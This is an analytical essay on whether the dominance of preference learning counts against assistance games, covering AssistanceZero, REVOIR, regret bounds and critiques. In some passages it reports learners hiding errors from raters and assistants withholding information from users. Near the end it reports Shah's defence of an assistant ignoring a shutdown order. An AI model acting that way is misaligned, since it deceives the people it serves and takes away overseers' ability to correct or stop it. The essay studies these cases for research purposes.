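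Modelling such beliefs can help but may not be enough. Lang, Foote and colleagues gave a learner the correct model of a simulated rater's beliefs in four versions of their software task. The learner found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback was consistent with several reward functions. In the fourth version, the same kind of ambiguity led the learner to keep hiding errors. They also prove that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

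A correct human model can give an assistant a reason to withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that fully share the human's goals. In one case, the person usually chooses the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. Suppose option A is better than option B by either 2.5 or 7.5 points, with equal probability. A person who knows only the average lead of 5 points chooses A 99.3 per cent of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula, for an expected gain of 4.97 points. If the assistant reveals the exact lead, the person chooses A only 92.4 per cent of the time when the lead is small, and the expected gain falls to 4.90. The assistant therefore does better by withholding the exact lead. Emmons and colleagues call this interference, not deception, because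 a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs about what it has left out.

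## What the dominance of preference learning shows about assistance

Developers have used preference learning to train most of the widely used chat assistants, and none of the pipelines described earlier solves an assistance game. Some people might take this as evidence against assistance itself. In steps, the argument from dominance is:

1. Developers could have used either approach.
2. Preference learning succeeded at scale, and assistance did not.
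3. Success at scale reflects merit.
4. Assistance is therefore a mistaken account of how AI systems should help people, or an unnecessary one because preference learning already gives the same benefits.

Nobody disputes that preference learning succeeded. The claim that assistance did not succeed could mean either that developers tried it and it failed or that they never tried it, and only a failed attempt would be much evidence about its merit.

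### Whether developers could have used assistance

The assistance game dates from 2016, but for most of the years since, nobody could apply it to a complicated task. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals, usually in small grid worlds with tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. They name two obstacles. The assistant must plan while uncertain about the reward parameters θ, which is intractable in general, and its designers need a human model that predicts how people will respond to the assistant. RLHF on single replies does not plan around a user's later actions, and its human model is the one-line Bradley-Terry formula.

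Developers who wanted to train a chat assistant in 2022 therefore had only one workable method, so the premise that both approaches were available is false for that period. Whether it is true now depends on how much algorithms for assistance games have improved.

### Solving a large assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a simplified version of Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human sees the plan of the house, so the plan is θ, which has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Counting every location and block type, there are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. An action earns 1 point if it brings the building a step closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it moves the building a step further away. The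 assistant needs to know little about the plan to dig out a foundation that the human has outlined, but a lot to add decorations.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions that led to more reward. PPO easily learned to build a house from a known plan, but it failed as an assistant. The reward was too noisy to learn from because it also depended on the human's actions and because sensible guesses about the plan were sometimes wrong. Early in training, placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, and this was the clearest pattern in the reward, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

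The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. This helped slightly, but the assistant was no longer playing an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could encourage an assistant to stop the human from building so it can do the work itself.

| Assistant | Human actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
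|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |

These averages come from tests with a simulated human on 1,000 houses that the assistants had not seen in training. The simulated human and AssistanceZero together also completed more of each house than the simulated human alone, 80 per cent compared with 71 per cent.

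AssistanceZero, the researchers' own algorithm, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, a way of simulating possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can simulate a game of Go because it is given the rules. An assistant can't simulate what happens next in the same way, because the human's next action and the reward both depend on θ. AssistanceZero's network therefore adds two outputs, or heads, to AlphaZero's two. AlphaZero's heads suggest actions and estimate future reward, and the new ones predict the human's next action and the type of block at each location in the plan.

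Before each move, the search runs many short simulations:

1. Pick an assistant action that looks promising or that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the plans that the network considers possible.
4. Repeat these steps until the simulation reaches a new situation, then use the network's estimate of future reward from there to update the value of every action along the way.

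The average in the third step is

Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) · p(θ | history)

where the sum is over all plans θ. Suppose that, given the human's actions so far, the network assigns a 70 per cent probability to stone at an empty location and 30 per cent to nothing. Placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, so it is worth doing. If the probabilities were reversed, the expected reward would be −0.4, and the assistant would do better to wait for more evidence.

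After each batch of play, training moves the action head towards the actions the search favoured. The prediction heads learn from the true plan and from what the simulated human did. The new network then plays the next batch, so AssistanceZero learns from fresh behaviour in rounds, as online preference learning does. But its reward depends on the plan, not on anyone's opinion of the result.

Two further tests help explain the improvement. Without the part of the network that retains information from earlier steps, the assistant gave no measurable help, so its usefulness depended on what it learned during the episode. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so by then the action head could help just as well without explicit planning.

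### Choosing a human model

The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. They then compared eight human models of three kinds:

- Two models learned by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible. They predicted real people's actions poorly and worked too fast, finishing nearly the whole house in ten minutes, when real people had finished 80 per cent.
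- Three models learned to imitate the recorded players. They predicted individual actions best, but small errors accumulated, and the best of them had finished only 41 per cent after ten minutes.
- Three models combined imitation with tree search, a method called piKL. They predicted actions almost as well as the imitation models and had finished 66 to 75 per cent after ten minutes.

Assistants trained with the first kind of model did worst, and those trained with piKL generally did best, even when the researchers paired them with other simulated humans. The choice of human model matters because an assistant can misread people whose behaviour the model predicts wrongly, as in the example of Alice's job application. A rational human model was a poor choice here, although it is the easiest to write down.

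### The missing comparison with preference learning

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two other ways of training an assistant. The pretrained assistant learned to predict a simulated human's actions from 10,000 sessions without seeing the plans, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing programs. The researchers then fine-tuned it to imitate the experienced player who had helped in nine of the recorded sessions. A piKL human needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the pretrained assistant, 241 with the fine-tuned one and 179 with AssistanceZero.

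Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying orders. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the human broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This is evidence that an assistant can learn a real person's goal and help with it in the same episode.

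However, none of the baselines learned from preferences. The fine-tuned assistant corresponds only to the stage before RLHF, in which a model imitates good answers. The researchers give several reasons for leaving RLHF out. In its usual form, no second agent acts in the environment, and annotators compare single replies. In Minecraft, annotators would have to compare single actions, more than half of which are movements, and it is hard to judge whether an assistant should have stepped left or up. The researchers add that imitation alone often comes close to RLHF in language models.

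Those reasons rule out comparing single actions, but people could still compare whole sessions. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues' experiment with teaching conversations shows that raters can compare complete interactions. In a similar Minecraft experiment, people could choose the better of two building sessions. Researchers would train a reward model on those choices, use the same tree search to train the assistant against that model, and repeat the process. No one has run this experiment, so AssistanceZero shows that a large assistance game is tractable but not that assistance beats iterated preference learning.

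The fine-tuned assistant was also a weak baseline. It learned from nine sessions with a human assistant, while AssistanceZero trained for about 8 million time steps and could calculate its reward from the true plan. That is a fair use of a simulator, but preference learning exists largely for tasks where nobody can calculate the true reward.

The comparison with PPO is more informative about the argument from dominance. In the same game with the same reward, the assistant built 0 per cent of the house with PPO with memory and 27 per cent with AssistanceZero. A researcher who had tried only PPO might have concluded that assistance doesn't work, when the problem was the algorithm.

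### Guarantees for repeated games

Researchers have also proved more about what assistance algorithms can achieve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (ICML 2026) studies the repeated game described earlier, in which the human's preference can change every round. The assistant sees only the human's action and the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward a different response would have produced.

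The paper measures performance by assistance regret. Over all rounds, this is

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The best pair, chosen with hindsight, consists of a policy for the human and one for the assistant. The factor α is the share of that pair's reward that the learners try to match, the 63 per cent mentioned earlier. If the best pair would average 0.8 points per round, low regret guarantees a long-run average of about 0.51.

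Checking every pair of policies is impractical, since there are 10²⁰ pairs with only ten preferences, ten human actions and ten responses. The algorithms treat the assistant's policy as a menu. Each human action is an item, the policy decides which response comes with it, and the human picks the best item for their current preference. An extra item adds no more value to a long menu than to a short one, because the long menu may already offer something as good. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and it lets efficient algorithms find a menu worth at least 63 per cent of the best one. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage if the complexity classes RP and NP are different.

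The human and the assistant must also learn to coordinate without a central planner. In the paper's solution, the human changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. For each human action, the assistant runs a separate algorithm that learns the best response and adjusts if the human starts to use the action differently. Ignoring logarithmic factors, total regret then grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. To make the guaranteed average shortfall per round ten times smaller, the pair may need 10,000 times as many rounds. If they agree beforehand on a code that uses sequences of human actions to represent assistant policies, the growth falls to √T, and 100 times as many rounds are enough. No algorithm can improve on √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

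These guarantees hold only under demanding conditions. The human has to follow the paper's algorithm, which repeatedly computes a good policy for both players, and real people don't do that. The assistant has to observe the true reward, whereas a product can usually observe only a rating or some other reaction. Each round contains just one exchange, so the assistant cannot ask a question and then use the answer. The paper leaves longer interactions with a fixed preference, such as the pie example, as an open problem.

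Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get their fast, exact solution by restricting the game instead. Their robot imagines a person who works alone, then a robot that learns by watching that person, then a person who chooses actions to teach that robot. The real robot interprets the actions it sees as this last person's. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that adding more imagined players would change nothing in games where one teaching action can reveal the goal, but many tasks do not reveal a person's goal so quickly.

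### Assistance games with language models

The goals people bring to a chatbot are harder to represent than a Minecraft plan, which can be a grid of blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues propose an assistance game for language models in which the user's and assistant's messages are the actions and the conversation so far is the state. Each value of θ is a task description from a large collection. A language model plays the user based on that description, perhaps after further training on real chats. The reward comes from the language-model judge described earlier.

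Developers have already built systems with most of these parts. CollabLLM gives a simulated user a hidden goal and rewards the assistant partly for the final result. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes a similar arrangement based on real chat logs, in which the judge has access to the user's intent but the assistant does not. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) creates hidden goals by withholding parts of a complete specification, and varies how much the assistant may interact with the user. If these systems count as assistance, assistance is more common in current research than people who make the argument from dominance assume.

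The simulated user is a weak point in the proposal. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that prompting an assistant model to act as a user works poorly, and instead trains a model on what real users had written. Assistants performed worse with this more realistic user, which suggests that the usual simulators make the task too easy.

Another approach skips training and solves a small assistance game whenever a request comes in. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, argue that existing algorithms for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals and actions expressed in ordinary language. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model do each part of the calculation:

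1. Write down several possible intentions behind the request, and weight each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. Propose questions, and simulate how a user with each intention would answer.
3. Estimate how good the assistant's next action would be after each answer, average the results, and subtract the cost of asking.
4. Compare this with the value of acting now, and choose the better option.

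If the user can correct mistakes, the value of acting now includes what the assistant would learn from a correction. In tests on ambiguous questions with one of the smaller models, REVOIR was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell when corrections became possible, while the other methods kept asking questions as if their answers could not be corrected.

The researchers also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences in its context, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of these unstated preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR ran on an ordinary instruction-following model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, so developers can combine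 assistance with the usual training.

But REVOIR recovers only part of assistance. It looks one question ahead, and in the cooking tasks it asked all its questions before starting to cook. A robot that worked this way could decide whether Alice's answer was worth waiting for, but it would not make the crust in the meantime. The tests used only simulated users, although the simulator differed from REVOIR's own user model.

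### Objections on the merits

Rohin Shah, whose 2020 paper made the case for assistance, no longer considers it a promising way to build advanced AI. In online comments, Shah still calls assistance games a great framework and compares them to mathematical poetry about what we want. Shah objects that the framework gives developers no method for building a system that fits the description.

On this view, deep learning is a search for a program that scores well on the training data. The capable part of the resulting AI is the program rather than the search, so to get the safety benefits of assistance, the program itself would have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. Training only constrains the program's behavior on the training inputs, and many different programs behave the same way on them. Some of these programs reason like an assistant, but others don't,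 such as the policy that asks a question whenever its input contains the word "sort". Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, where designers could write the uncertainty in directly.

AssistanceZero has this kind of explicit design. It predicts the goal separately and uses that prediction in a search. The action head could later help without the search, so explicit planning can train a network to assist. This partly answers Shah, but only for behaviour. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so good results on them do not show how the network would act in an unfamiliar situation.

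Shah's objection applies equally to preference learning, which also selects a program by how it behaves in training. The objection therefore cannot explain why preference learning became dominant, but it is a reason to doubt that choosing either approach determines how the trained system reasons.

A contributor to the online discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda* reports a related criticism. The hard part is specifying how an AI system should correctly infer what a person wants from observing them, and an assistance game leaves this to its model of the human. Uncertainty about θ does not help if the rule for reducing it leads to the wrong answer. This is a serious objection to the idea that assistance solves alignment, but preference learning has the same gap. The Bradley-Terry formula is also a rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour, and it goes wrong when annotators approve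 of invented sources or flattery.

Lawrence Chan is more critical of the formal work itself. Chan's first machine learning paper, published in 2019, studied an assistance game in which the human has to discover their own preferences by trying things, like someone who has never tasted durian. At each step, the human suggests one of several options, the robot chooses one, and the human sees how good it was. The paper proved that a robot that ignores the human's learning can prevent the human from ever finding out which option they like best.

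In the 2026 retrospective *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still thinks this insight is correct but worries that the setting was too simple to be interesting. It was also unclear how to use the insight in a practical algorithm. The original paper avoided that question by training a recurrent network in simulation to find a good policy. More broadly, Chan concludes that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, that the formalisms were not very fruitful even as theory, and that researchers have largely abandoned them.

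The claim that assistance games were hard to apply fits the record up to 2025. It is weaker as a prediction, because training a network against simulated people is now a common way to train assistants for conversations. This was unusual when Chan began in 2017. "Largely abandoned" is a fair description of the theory because few people work on it, though Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and several others as working in the area.

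Whether the theory has been fruitful depends on what people wanted from it. It did not produce the method behind today's chatbots, but it led to REVOIR's rule for when to ask, and researchers in other fields have found similar models useful. *A decision theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* models the user and the assistant as two agents acting under uncertainty, to give researchers a common language for describing recommendation engines, adaptive systems and intelligent assistants.

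### Why preference learning could win anyway

The premise that success reflects merit ignores practical advantages that have little to do with how well an assistant ends up serving its user.

The first is the human time required. A worker can compare two responses in one sitting, but training on live interaction needs a person to take part in every episode. A person supplying the human actions in AssistanceZero's training at one per second would need 95 days without a break. Simulated users reduce this time, but someone has to build them and check that they resemble real people.

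Preference data is also easier to reuse. After the model has changed, a stored comparison still records which response an annotator preferred, even if it becomes less relevant. NVIDIA, for example, trained a reward model partly on existing comparisons. A stored conversation is less useful for assistance because it records how one user replied to one message, but not how that user would have replied to a question the assistant never asked.

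Common evaluations are also biased toward preference learning. In the sorted customer list example, annotators who compare single replies prefer a guess to a question, although asking is better over the whole task. If a company trained one model with each approach and used this test to choose between them, it would discard the better assistant, and its choice would look like evidence that preference learning works better.

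A defender of the argument can rightly reply that low cost is a merit, since a training method that nobody can afford is a bad one. The defender can add that companies with large budgets would have paid for assistance if it offered large gains. But companies can respond only to gains they measure, and single-reply tests miss the gains that matter here. Fashion in training also changes quickly. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had no separate preference stage, and if dominance were a reliable sign of merit, preference learning's decline in some pipelines would count against it.

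The evidence also contradicts the claim that assistance is unnecessary because preference learning already provides its benefits. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, leading models completed far fewer tasks when they had to decide what to ask than when they had all the information. In REVOIR's tests, models that reason at length before answering showed a similar weakness. With more reasoning, they generally asked fewer questions and apparently used the extra reasoning to polish an answer to a request they might have misunderstood. These results show that current training leaves the problem unsolved, but they do not prove that solving assistance games would fix it.

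### Three roles for assistance

People use "assistance" for three different things, and the success of preference learning bears on each of them differently.

| Role of assistance | Claim | Evidence against it would be | Does dominance count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Solving assistance games is a practical way to train assistants | High costs, or worse results than other methods | Yes, mainly on cost |
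| Description of good behaviour | A good assistant learns what its user wants while it helps | Cases where people should not want such an assistant | Hardly at all |
| Standard for judging methods | Comparison with an optimal assistant shows what a method lacks | Rankings that do not match how well people are served | Hardly at all |

Assistance has fallen behind preference learning as a training algorithm. Developers had good reasons to choose preference learning, which worked with the models, data and budgets they had, and the conditions attached to the newer algorithms show how much work remains. The dominance of preference learning is stronger evidence about the past, when nobody could solve a large assistance game, than about the future, because AssistanceZero removed one obstacle and no one has yet run a fair comparison.

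Assistance describes good behaviour, however developers produce it, so a chatbot trained entirely on comparisons could fit the description, as Shah pointed out. The serious challenges to it come from examples of what an optimal assistant might do, not from how widely preference learning is used. Such an assistant may withhold information from a person who would use it badly, as Emmons and colleagues showed, or ignore an order to shut off. Shah accepts ignoring the order, arguing that good parents would not give in to a toddler's angry wish to be rid of them. That defence works only if the assistant's understanding of the person is a better guide to what they want than the order is, and an assistant with a wrong human model may be confident and mistaken.

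A rival description of assistance does not require the assistant to work out what people want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the human's empowerment, meaning how much the human's actions influence what happens later. For example, a robot that makes a pie crust and leaves the filling to Alice gives her more influence than one that bakes an apple pie whatever she does. The paper proves that increasing empowerment helps people achieve their goals on average, assuming those goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Most people's goals are not spread evenly, and a robot that knew Alice well could do more for her than keep her options open.

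*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. Its assistant learns from existing human text to complete the predictable parts and stop where the next step is uncertain, leaving the design decisions to the programmer. Like preference learning, this method needs only stored data. If empowerment turns out to serve people better, that will be evidence against assistance as a description of good behaviour, whereas the popularity of RLHF is not.

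Assistance can be a useful standard even if nobody ever trains a model by solving an assistance game. In the pie example, the best policy earns 9 points and a policy that only guesses earns 5, however developers trained them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use assistance as a standard when they fault other methods for ignoring the penalty for asking a question or the chance of a later correction. For realistic tasks, though, nobody can calculate the optimum exactly, and any estimate depends on the assumed penalties and human model. For example, if the penalty for asking Alice a question were 5 points instead of 1, guessing and making the crust first would be equally good.
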